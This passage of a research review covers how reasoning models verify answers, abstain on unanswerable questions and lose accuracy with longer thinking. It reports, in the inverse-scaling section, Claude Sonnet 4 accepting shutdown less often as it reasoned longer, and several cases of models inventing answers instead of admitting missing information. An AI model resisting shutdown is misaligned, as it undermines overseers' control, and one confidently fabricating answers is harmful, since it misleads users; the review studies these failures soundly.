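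The model breaks the question into separate requirements, then searches for an answer several times. For each candidate answer, it looks for evidence on every requirement and marks that requirement "supported", "not found" or "contradicted". The candidate's score is the share of requirements that are supported. The process stops early if a candidate meets every requirement. Otherwise, the model picks the candidate with the highest score.

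With detailed checks and up to four attempts per question, GPT-5-mini's average accuracy on four search tests rose from 59.2% for a single attempt to 67.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 71.3% to 76.9%. Majority voting over four attempts reached only 60.1% and 73.1%. Picking the answer with the highest stated confidence reached 65.8% and 75.5%, so the detailed checks account for only part of the improvement. This result also suggests that stated confidence is more useful when the model has documents to base it on.

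In one variation, the researchers counted "not found" as "supported", and GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, almost the same as the 49.5% it got from a single attempt. A review that accepted claims without evidence, as long as nothing contradicted them, therefore added almost nothing to accuracy on this benchmark. A model that reviews an obscure date from memory can seldom apply a stricter test.

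People who read the evidence agreed with about 96% of the model's judgments, though they reviewed only ten candidate answers per model. The checks also revealed mistakes in the test. The BrowseComp-Plus question about an animated film originally included the false clue that the article's author had won the AIA Henry Adams Medal. The model found no evidence for this, and the researchers confirmed that the winner was a different person with the same name.

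A model with the right document can still miss an error if it checks the wrong thing. In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models financial reports and had them review their own draft answers. In one example, the draft swapped two figures from a table. When the model reviewed it, it confirmed that both numbers appeared in the report but didn't correct the swap.

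The researchers scored each draft by the facts that a complete answer must contain. A general request to verify and revise recovered 8.1% of the facts that the draft had missed or got wrong, and damaged 6.7% of those it had right. At these rates, a review improves a draft only if more than $6.7/(8.1+6.7)$, or 45%, of the facts are missing or wrong. A more selective method recovered 14.6% and damaged 2.1%. It estimated whether a draft needed repair, pointed the model to the relevant passage, and limited what the model could change. But in most of the tests, the method had learned where these models go wrong from thousands of questions with known answers, so it too relied on outside information.

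### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

Apart from lucky guesses, a model can generally correct its answer on review only if it already has the relevant knowledge. Even then, it may not use that knowledge.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed this by planting the same error in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. The errors ranged from 1 + 1 = 3 to faulty steps in longer calculations. If a model corrects the user's error but not the identical one in its own response, it can't be short of knowledge. Tsui measures this gap as

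$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{share corrected in its own response}}{\text{share corrected in the user's message}}$$

A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, because its correction rate is 65% lower for its own errors. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui also found that the training data of ordinary chat models rarely contains words such as "wait" and "however", while data generated by reasoning models often does. Reasoning models may therefore have a smaller blind spot.

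The results were much weaker for the models' own mistakes. When Tsui presented these as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Models probably make most of their mistakes on questions that are hard for them, so they may have missed many of the others because they lacked the relevant knowledge, although Tsui's test can't confirm this.

A reviewer needs less knowledge to lower confidence in an answer than to correct it. Even a reviewer that can't give the year Mylopoulos became a Fellow could detect that the reasoning includes quotes from a list the model couldn't open. That wouldn't reveal the right year, but it would be a good reason to answer "I don't know".

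## Questions that have no answer

One test question is how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 meters above the ground. The question lists four speeds as options but gives neither the ladder's length nor the speed of its foot, so nobody can answer it. The reasoning model s1.1, a later version of s1, identified that the length was missing. It then tried lengths of 5, 3√2 and 6 meters, worked backwards from the four options, and answered 6√2 meters per second.

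Noticing the missing length was all the model needed to decline, but it answered anyway.

### Six reasons to decline

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) at Meta included the ladder question in *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It also contains answerable questions, so a model can't do well by declining every question. The researchers distinguish six kinds of question that a model should decline to answer.

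| Kind | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Explain that nobody has chosen a host yet |
| Missing context | A counselor advised Betty and James. Who wants to major in STEM? | Point out that the text doesn't tell |
| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? | Ask which team |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | Point out that he didn't |
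| Subjective | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? | Explain that it depends on the criteria |
| Outdated | What is the audience score of the latest season of *The Rings of Power*? | Warn that the score may have changed since training |

OLMo 7B, a small non-reasoning model, answered that Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer* in 1938 and 1939. For the question about Betty and James, it quoted a sentence about Betty's interest in computer science that was not in the text.

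A response counts as abstention if it asks for the missing detail, corrects the premise or expresses clear doubt, even without the words "I don't know". A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, made these judgments and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its instructions included the label showing whether the tested model should have abstained, which may have biased borderline decisions. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the absolute figures.

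Of the 20 models, Qwen 2.5 32B abstained most often, declining on average 71% of the questions it should have declined. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 reached 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. The models did almost perfectly on one set of unknowable questions but almost never abstained on medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient. They rarely declined questions that did have an answer.

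### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

To find out what reasoning training changes, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The table shows average results across the datasets.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Abstained when it should | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
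| Qwen 2.5 32B → s1.1 | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |

The paper reports an average fall in abstention of 24%, which is the mean of drops of 20 and 28 percentage points. Relative to how often the ordinary models abstained, the average fall is about 35%.

This is a large effect, but it comes from only two pairs of models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 66% of the questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%, so reasoning models don't all abstain much less. The way the researchers ended the reasoning may also have contributed to the difference. After at most 4,000 tokens, they made s1.1 start its reply with "Final Answer", and they used a similar cue for the DeepSeek model. These cues encourage answering more than asking for the missing detail, and the ordinary models didn't get them.

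The researchers took mathematics and science problems from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU and GPQA and deleted everything before the final question. They also used UMWP, an existing set of unanswerable word problems. The reasoning models abstained less than their counterparts on these problems too, although they had been trained mainly on mathematics and science. One GPQA problem was reduced to "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?" s1.1 chose "ribosome to the proteasome" and supported it with an account of how cells mark faulty proteins for destruction.

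### Larger budgets and better prompts

The researchers also cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens to isolate the effect of thinking time. With a higher limit, the model solved more of the intact problems, but its abstention rate did not improve on GSM8K and fell on UMWP. On GPQA and MMLU, the distilled DeepSeek model also became more accurate but abstained less. On the easier sets, it often stopped before 512 tokens, so raising the limit had little effect.

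Some of this decline may come from the low starting point. A model forced to stop mid-calculation may abstain because it hasn't reached an answer, even if it hasn't noticed that the problem is flawed.

At low reasoning effort, o1 abstained on 63% of the unanswerable GPQA questions, compared with 78% at medium effort and 60% at high. On the two mathematics sets, its abstention rate changed by at most 3 percentage points. The evidence that more thinking reduces abstention on unanswerable questions therefore comes mainly from two open models.

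Kirichenko and colleagues prompted both reasoning and ordinary models to answer "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to question incorrect assumptions. The models abstained more often, with little increase in needless abstentions. The researchers doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. But some of the failures may have less to do with reasoning than with what the question implies. Four answer options imply that one of them is right, and a model without other instructions may guess which one the examiner intended.

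### Do models know that they can't answer?

The judge in AbstentionBench detected more expressions of doubt when its input included the reasoning chains as well as the final answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this gap between reasoning and answer in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on SUM, a set of competition problems made unsolvable by changes such as deleting a key fact or adding an unrealistic condition.

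The prompt included instructions not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models still abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems in the test set.

Not all the failures were wrong answers. One problem asks for

$$[(1\otimes 2)\otimes 3]-[1\otimes(2\otimes 3)]$$

without defining the operation ⊗. In the example that Liu and colleagues give, the model considers that the problem may lack information, then wonders whether the operation is associative, and keeps going in this way. R1-Distill-Llama-8B failed to finish within 10,000 tokens on 55% of the unsolvable problems. It made up an answer on 28% and abstained on 17%. For this model, a long chain more often ended in no answer than in a confident wrong one.

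The researchers tested whether the models had detected the flaw by interrupting the failed chains at several points and asking for an answer. In more than half of the chains that had never finished, the model answered "I don't know" at least once. The share was lower for chains that had ended in a made-up answer. The researchers also asked the models why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often explained it correctly. This second test is weak evidence that the models had detected the flaw on their own, because the researchers revealed it was there by asking the question.

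The other evidence comes from the models' internal activations. Liu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from these activations whether a problem is solvable, using 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. Its accuracy on new problems rose as the reasoning progressed and exceeded 80% by the end for most models.

The models' activations therefore contain information about whether a problem is solvable. But a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use to choose its answer. A probe may also respond to signs of difficulty, such as a reasoning chain that keeps repeating the same steps. "Err knowingly" reasonably describes the ladder example, where the model writes that the length is missing. For the other failures, the evidence shows only that the model could have used a warning sign.

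### A remedy without retraining

Liu and colleagues ran the probe at intervals during the reasoning. When it indicated that a problem was unsolvable, they inserted a warning that the question might lack information and told the model not to guess. They also let the model stop early. The table gives percentages for the SUM test set without and with this method.

| Model | Abstained on unsolvable problems | Right on solvable problems |
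|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 → 60.9 | 62.0 → 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 → 73.9 | 69.7 → 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 → 74.3 | 70.4 → 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 → 75.3 | 60.9 → 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 → 78.2 | 66.6 → 65.0 |

The models abstained much more often and lost little accuracy, at most about seven of the 284 solvable problems in the test set. They also abstained for the right reason on 53% to 69% of the unsolvable problems, so most of the new abstentions were not automatic.

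Stopping early without the warning increased the share of made-up answers, from 28% to 33% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 17% to 30% for Qwen3-8B, even though R1-Distill-Llama-8B finished more of its chains. A model that must stop before it recognizes the flaw may invent a condition to fill the gap, so less thinking is not a remedy unless something also prompts the model to abstain.

The method needs access to a model's activations and thousands of labelled problems, so users of a closed model can't apply it. The gains were smaller on UMWP, where the stronger models already did well, with Qwen3-14B going from 82% to 93%.

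### Misleading images

Some questions do have an answer but are worded to lead the model away from it. In *When Slower Isn’t Truer*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50 models that accept images. Fifty annotators helped collect 5,000 images, most of them misleading, such as optical illusions and photos that show only part of an object.

Each image came with three multiple-choice questions. The first was about something plainly visible, such as the number of people. The second used misleading wording, such as asking how far the sun is from a person's foot in a photo where the two seem close. The third was based on a false argument, such as asking whether horses can play the accordion after claiming that they are as intelligent as a five-year-old child. Average accuracy fell from 82% on the first kind to 55% on the second and 45% on the third.

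Reasoning models did worse than ordinary chat models from the same family and were also worse calibrated. The chat model Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an expected calibration error of 0.188, compared with 0.325 for its reasoning counterpart, QVQ-72B.

Those differences could come from training. Fang and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly by telling five chat models to reason step by step, without retraining them. All five became less accurate on these questions, by 2.8 to 8.3 percentage points, so writing out the reasoning did harm by itself.

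The researchers suggest that reasoning models search "depth-first", adopting one interpretation of the image early and elaborating on it, while chat models consider more alternatives. Similarly, gpt-oss-20b committed early to the year 2005. But the researchers based this suggestion on reading the models' responses, and neither experiment varied how many interpretations a model considered. Every question also had a right option, so the study measured how easily models are misled and did not test whether they abstain when they should.

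### Why guessing can pay

Kalai and colleagues propose that models guess because the usual tests reward it. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by answering and none by abstaining. Answering therefore gives a higher average score whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

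One survey of ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 1–10 scale on which abstaining may score lower than a partly invented answer. A test with only answerable questions also doesn't reward a model for noticing that a problem lacks information needed to solve it.

They recommend stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Answering then pays only if

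$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p>t$$

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3. A model that is 75% likely to be right can expect 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points from answering, the same as from abstaining. At 60% it would lose 0.6 points on average, and at 90% it would gain 0.6. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, as in "Jeopardy Odds" and AA-Omniscience's net score.

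OpenAI, where three of the four researchers work, illustrated the problem in a blog post about the paper by comparing o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. The last three columns show what each model would score per 100 questions under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
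| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, both models would have scored higher by declining every question, but neither was told of such a penalty. Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering, so that the same model can guess freely on one test and be cautious on another.

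### How far the incentive argument goes

The arithmetic is certain, and the survey shows that the incentive exists in widely used tests. But the claim that this incentive is a main reason finished models still guess is a conjecture. Developers don't necessarily train on the benchmark's scoring rule, and outsiders can't easily tell how much a company's leaderboard position influences its training. Several models decline many obscure questions even though the common tests give them no credit for doing so.

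Some evidence points to training by reward. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI result in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training and less so after reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model, after each stage of its training. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, lowered average abstention from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

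Those drops are far smaller than the 20- and 28-point drops in the comparison of reasoning models. The two reasoning models in that comparison were also trained to imitate another model's reasoning chains, so the reward for right answers can only have affected them indirectly. On questions with missing context, most of Tülu's decline came earlier, when it was trained on example conversations. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that too few of those examples contained incomplete questions.

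The incentive argument also doesn't explain why thinking time matters. If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is rewarded as much at low effort as at high effort, yet gpt-oss-20b declined many questions at low effort and answered them at high effort. A fuller explanation must include something that changes during reasoning, such as the made-up support that accumulates in a long chain. The reward could then explain why the model treats weak support as sufficient.

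Another objection concerns the theory's account of initial training. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no real notion of truth, because it counts anything the source documents could contain as a "fact". By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. This limits what the framework can establish about truthfulness, but the scoring argument doesn't depend on the framework.

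Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that search doesn't remove the incentive. If a search finds nothing useful, a test without penalties still rewards a guess.

### Training models to abstain

The same penalty can serve as a training reward. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem under DeepSeek's method, getting 4 right and 8 wrong and abstaining on 4. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the mean reward is −1.25 and the standard deviation about 1.79. A right answer then scores +1.26, an abstention +0.70 and a wrong answer −0.98, so training makes abstaining more likely.

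This example also shows how the penalty could reduce accuracy. The model was right in a third of the attempts in which it answered, and with more practice it might have learned to solve the problem reliably. Instead, the penalty partly teaches it to give up. And if the model never abstains in the 16 attempts, the reward can't reinforce abstaining.

Adding unanswerable problems to the training data is a more direct approach. Song, Shi and Zhao, who created SUM, reported in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) that ordinary reinforcement training could make models refuse unanswerable problems more than 80% less often. When 10% of the training problems came from SUM, the models regained much of their ability to abstain, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

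Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. The model gives an answer and a probability $q$ that it is right. It earns a point for a right answer and loses the squared error of its stated probability, the quantity averaged in the Brier score. If its true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]$$

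This is highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore earns more reward by finding better answers and by reporting low confidence in weak ones. In the experiments, this reward improved calibration considerably without reducing accuracy.

These training experiments date from 2025 and used much smaller models than the flagship models of late 2026. Gemini 4 Argon declines most of the obscure questions that it can't answer, but recognizing that a problem lacks a condition is a different skill. A model could decline to guess an award date and still make up the length of a ladder when a problem leaves it out.

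## Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

The ladder question left out a length that the model needed. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) instead uses questions that contain everything the model needs, plus irrelevant details.

In one problem, the model has a board game and a video game. There is a 13% probability that they are imported, and a friend thinks the number of games is probably even and very unlikely to be above 38. The model must say how many games there are. With thinking turned off, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 2. With a thinking budget of 16,384 tokens, it reached the answer 2 more than once, but each time it returned to the percentage, which seemed too precise to be meaningless. It settled on 26, because 13 × 2 is even and below 38.

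A model that gets the question right without thinking clearly has the information it needs, so missing knowledge can't explain the mistake.

### Counting, grades, puzzles and survival

Gema and colleagues tested nine reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open models DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B.

The board-game question is one of 2,500 counting questions with irrelevant numbers. Another 2,500 have irrelevant snippets of Python code instead. Each question contains one to five distractors, and the right answer is always 2.

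A smaller set of questions imitates famous paradoxes. One mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often recognized the birthday paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution. o3 did better when the researchers added more distractors, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognize.

The second task was to predict a student's grade, from 0 to 10, from facts such as daily hours of study and sleep. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. For a student who studied 6.2 hours a day and had a grade of 7.3, Claude Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without thinking, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. Its prediction fell as it gave more weight to the student's short sleep and nine daily hours of physical activity. Such data don't determine a grade exactly, so this task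 is partly information-limited. When the prompt included other students with their grades, more thinking no longer made the predictions worse, except for o3-mini.

The third task was a set of 200 logic puzzles known as zebra puzzles. In one, eight people stand in a row, each with a different hobby, sport, favorite flower and so on, and the model must use dozens of clues to find the position of the person who supports the Tennessee Titans. The researchers estimate that solving the largest puzzles directly takes about 6,400 tokens, well within the 16,000 they allowed.

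The researchers also asked questions about AI safety that have no factually correct answer. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its responses that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

### Does the length cause the errors?

Confusion may make a model both think for longer and get the answer wrong. If so, making it think less wouldn't help.

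Whether this objection applies depends on how the researchers varied the length. In one version, they gave each model a token budget and told it to use the full amount, or set OpenAI's models to low, medium or high effort. In the other version, they set no budget, drew five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared the accuracy of each rank.

The researchers addressed the objection by choosing each budget before the model saw the question, so large budgets didn't go mainly to runs that were already confused. They also averaged accuracy over all runs with the same budget, however long each run was. If accuracy falls as the budget grows, something about the larger budget must have caused the fall.

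Ranking each question's answers by their natural length rules out the explanation that longer answers are less accurate because they come from harder questions. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) confirms that models write more on harder problems, but here each question contributes one answer to every rank. The ranking still can't show that length causes errors, because a run may become long after it has gone wrong.

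The table gives the number of models, out of nine, whose results clearly got worse with longer reasoning.

| Task | Assigned budget | Natural length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, irrelevant numbers | 3 | 7 |
| Counting, irrelevant code | 3 | 2 |
| Grades, no examples in the prompt | 4 | 2 |
| Zebra puzzles | 0 | 9 |

The two methods gave conflicting results on the zebra puzzles. With assigned budgets, four models improved with more thinking and five fluctuated. (The paper's main text describes DeepSeek R1 as getting much worse, but its summary table doesn't.) At natural length, all nine became less accurate as their reasoning grew longer. The longest answers often tested one arrangement after another and second-guessed earlier deductions, which a model might do after an early mistake, so the natural-length result is poor evidence that extra thinking harms performance on these puzzles.

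On the counting questions with irrelevant numbers, larger assigned reasoning budgets lowered accuracy only for the three Claude models. Larger budgets raised accuracy for o4-mini, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, but when no budget was assigned, these models' longer answers were more often wrong than their shorter ones.

Claude Opus 4 provides the clearest evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy. As its assigned reasoning budget grew, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% on questions with irrelevant numbers, and to about 80% on questions with irrelevant code. The largest drop in the paper, from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek R1 on questions with five distractors, comes from the natural-length comparison. R1 showed no such drop with assigned budgets, so the 40-point drop can't be attributed to longer reasoning.

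Even with assigned budgets, the wording of the prompt may contribute to the decline along with the extra tokens. The prompt told the model in capital letters that it must use all its thinking tokens, which may suggest that a question about two games has a hidden difficulty. Gema and colleagues therefore ran another version in which the model could stop early. The Claude models still lost accuracy when the distractors were numbers, but with code distractors, Opus 4 lost less accuracy than it had under the original prompt. The instruction to use every token may explain part of the decline, but probably not all.

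### Where accuracy did not fall

Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 kept their accuracy as they reasoned longer on four standard sets of grade-school arithmetic word problems, including one, GSM-IC, that adds irrelevant information. But the models used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these problems, so the result doesn't show what happens with much longer reasoning.

Distracting remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or the behavior of AI models lowered accuracy on the counting questions by at most about 2 points. The models seem to go wrong mainly when the irrelevant material looks usable in a calculation. Gema and colleagues built their tasks to produce declines in accuracy, so the results show that this failure occurs but not how common it is in ordinary use.

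*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the natural-length comparison on existing benchmarks. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others, which covered multi-step questions and customer service for a shop. With distractors, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks for every model. The distractors also made the models write more, so following a distractor may both lengthen a run and make it more likely to be wrong.

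### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025), in *Sample More to Think Less*, found a similar pattern in competition mathematics. They had Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus answer each problem from the 2025 AIME many times. On 72% of the problems that the model answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, the longer answers were more likely to be wrong. That percentage is based on at most 30 problems.

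A model's longer answers to a problem can be wrong more often than its shorter answers to the same problem even when the extra reasoning improves accuracy, so this comparison doesn't show that length causes errors. Suppose that in half of its attempts at a problem, a model starts well, finishes in 4,000 tokens, and is right 90% of the time. In the other half, it makes an early mistake, takes 12,000 tokens, and recovers 30% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 60%. If no attempt with an early mistake had recovered by 4,000 tokens, stopping every attempt at that point would lower accuracy to 45%.

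*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a model whose first reasoning step points to a wrong answer usually ends with a wrong answer. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a hypothesis from the s1 paper that short answers come from runs that start on the right path, and long ones from runs that struggle to recover from flawed reasoning. This is unlikely to fully explain the link between long answers and errors, because *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* also found that models wrote roughly as much after a correct first step as after a wrong one.

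Shrivastava and colleagues also used training to change answer length. Ordinary reinforcement learning had increased the average answer on the 2025 AIME from 10,900 to 14,800 tokens. Their method, which samples more attempts and trains only on the shortest, removed 46% of that increase without lowering accuracy. This suggests that many of the extra tokens were useless, but not that they were harmful. If they had caused many errors, removing them should have raised accuracy noticeably, although a cut of about 1,800 tokens may have been too small to show this.

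Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, cite the 72% figure to argue that models often keep reasoning after they should stop. The team, from Beihang University and ByteDance, had a small distilled DeepSeek model explore several reasoning chains at once and keep the ones it assigned the highest average probability. On 100 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, and the average number of thinking tokens fell from 3,126 to 2,213. But the method selects a better chain that is also shorter, so it doesn't test what would happen if the model stopped earlier on the same chain.

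### Thinking longer and guessing more widely

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested three distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using budget forcing, which repeatedly inserts "Wait" to prolong a model's reasoning. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy was 82.2% at its usual length of about 385 thinking tokens. Accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000.

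The researchers imposed the extra length on every question, so confusion can't explain this fall in accuracy. The fall is also consistent with the stable results that Gema and colleagues found on GSM8K, because their reasoning chains stayed below 1,000 tokens and the decline here began beyond that length.

Ghosal and colleagues propose that extra thinking makes a model's answers more varied, which at first helps and then hurts. In their simplified model, answers are numbers that follow a bell curve with standard deviation $v$. The reward for an answer is another bell curve, with width $w$ and its peak at the right answer. If the model's average answer is a distance $d$ from the right one, and $s=\sqrt{v^2+w^2}$ is the combined spread, the average reward is

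$$\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}$$

As the answers spread out, the exponential factor grows because more answers fall near the right one, while the first factor shrinks because the answers are spread more thinly. The average reward is highest when the combined spread $s$ equals the distance $d$.

Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model's answers follow a bell curve, rounded to whole numbers. The table gives the model's chance of answering 10.

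| Standard deviation | Average answer 7 | Average answer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 38% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 13% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 4.0% |

If a model's answers are usually off by 3, some extra variation makes it more accurate, but a lot makes it less accurate. If its average answer is already right, any extra variation lowers accuracy. The model hasn't become better at solving the problem in either case, which is why Ghosal and colleagues call the early gains an illusion.

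They measured the variation by drawing several answers after each "Wait" and calculating their entropy, which is higher when the answers disagree more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 between 385 and 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, a harder set, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy increased by 1.5%. It then reached 3.0 at about 16,000 tokens, where accuracy was 78.3%, below the 83.2% of normal thinking. (Answers that vary more between runs needn't come with lower stated confidence, which rose with effort in some experiments.)

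These measurements fit the theory, but they don't establish that wider guessing produced the early gains. To go from 82.2% to 87.3% on GSM8K, the model had to correct at least 29% of its wrong answers. Random variation could do that only if the right answer was often close to being the model's first choice. The model may also have corrected real mistakes, which the theory leaves out by holding the average answer fixed. The rise in entropy doesn't show why accuracy later fell, because entropy would rise whether repeated "Waits" made the model guess at random or abandon right answers.

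Ghosal and colleagues recommend spending the same number of tokens on majority voting instead of one long chain of reasoning. With about 16,000 tokens per question, voting raised the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K by 10.1% over normal thinking, while one long chain lowered it. The benefit is less consistent in newer models. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), drawing five answers instead of one raised GPT-5.2's accuracy but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by 3.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. With 20 answers, Claude solved 14 of 22 hard problems but got 18 of 78 easy ones wrong.

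### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), increased the difficulty of the task instead of the thinking time, using four puzzles whose size could be varied. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

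The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the versions without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, thinking helped. Beyond a certain size, all the models failed almost completely. Near that point, the reasoning models began to use fewer thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, although they were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens.

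*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that some of these failures come from the test. The models had to write out every move, and a tower of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, which should fit within the 64,000-token limit, but fifteen take 32,767, which would exceed it even at two tokens per move. The comment suggests that models have some awareness of such limits, which could explain why they gave up early on tall towers. A more basic problem is that the researchers used a three-person boat for all the larger groups in River Crossing, and with that boat the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. A model that correctly said so would have received no credit.

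The output limit can't explain every failure. In Checker Jumping, another of the puzzles, $2n$ checkers take $(n+1)^2-1$ moves, so 20 checkers take only 120. But even without these flaws, the collapse on large puzzles wouldn't show that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because the puzzles got harder while the models' reasoning got shorter. The results on small puzzles are more relevant, since they suggest that reasoning can be useless or slightly harmful when a task is easy.

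### Effort levels in newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of Gema and colleagues' tasks or Apple's puzzles on the leading models of 2026. The closest recent evidence is from *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), which tested models at several assigned effort levels on words such as "here" or "this", whose meaning depends on the context. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each type of case so that the most common type doesn't dominate.

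GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at its highest setting. Three other models did worse when effort increased: Claude Opus 4.6 from high to max, Gemini 3 Pro from low to high, and Gemini 3 Flash from medium to high. The declines were small for Claude and Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores varied by no more than 0.024 across all settings. On Argo-Bench, two newer models also did no better at their highest effort level.

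Neither test was designed to distract the models, so neither shows whether a 2026 model would still count two games as 26. For ordinary users, the wasted money may matter more than the lost accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.965 at low effort for $0.003 per question, while GPT-5.2 at its highest setting scored slightly less and cost more than 18 times as much.

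## Unpublished problems in mathematics and unseen game environments

The puzzles and word problems in those tests are variations on familiar types. A research question in mathematics can be new in a stronger sense, because nobody has published an answer. The answer still follows from definitions and known theorems, so the information bound doesn't prevent a model from working it out. Longer thinking may help, provided there is a way to distinguish a real proof from text that only looks like one.

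The First Proof project tests AI systems on questions of this kind. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented the first batch of ten questions on 5 February. Each came from the research of one of the eleven authors, who had a proof of about five pages or less and had not put it online. Most were lemmas, intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem. The organizers posted their answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February, giving people about a week to try the questions.

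### Two correct answers out of ten

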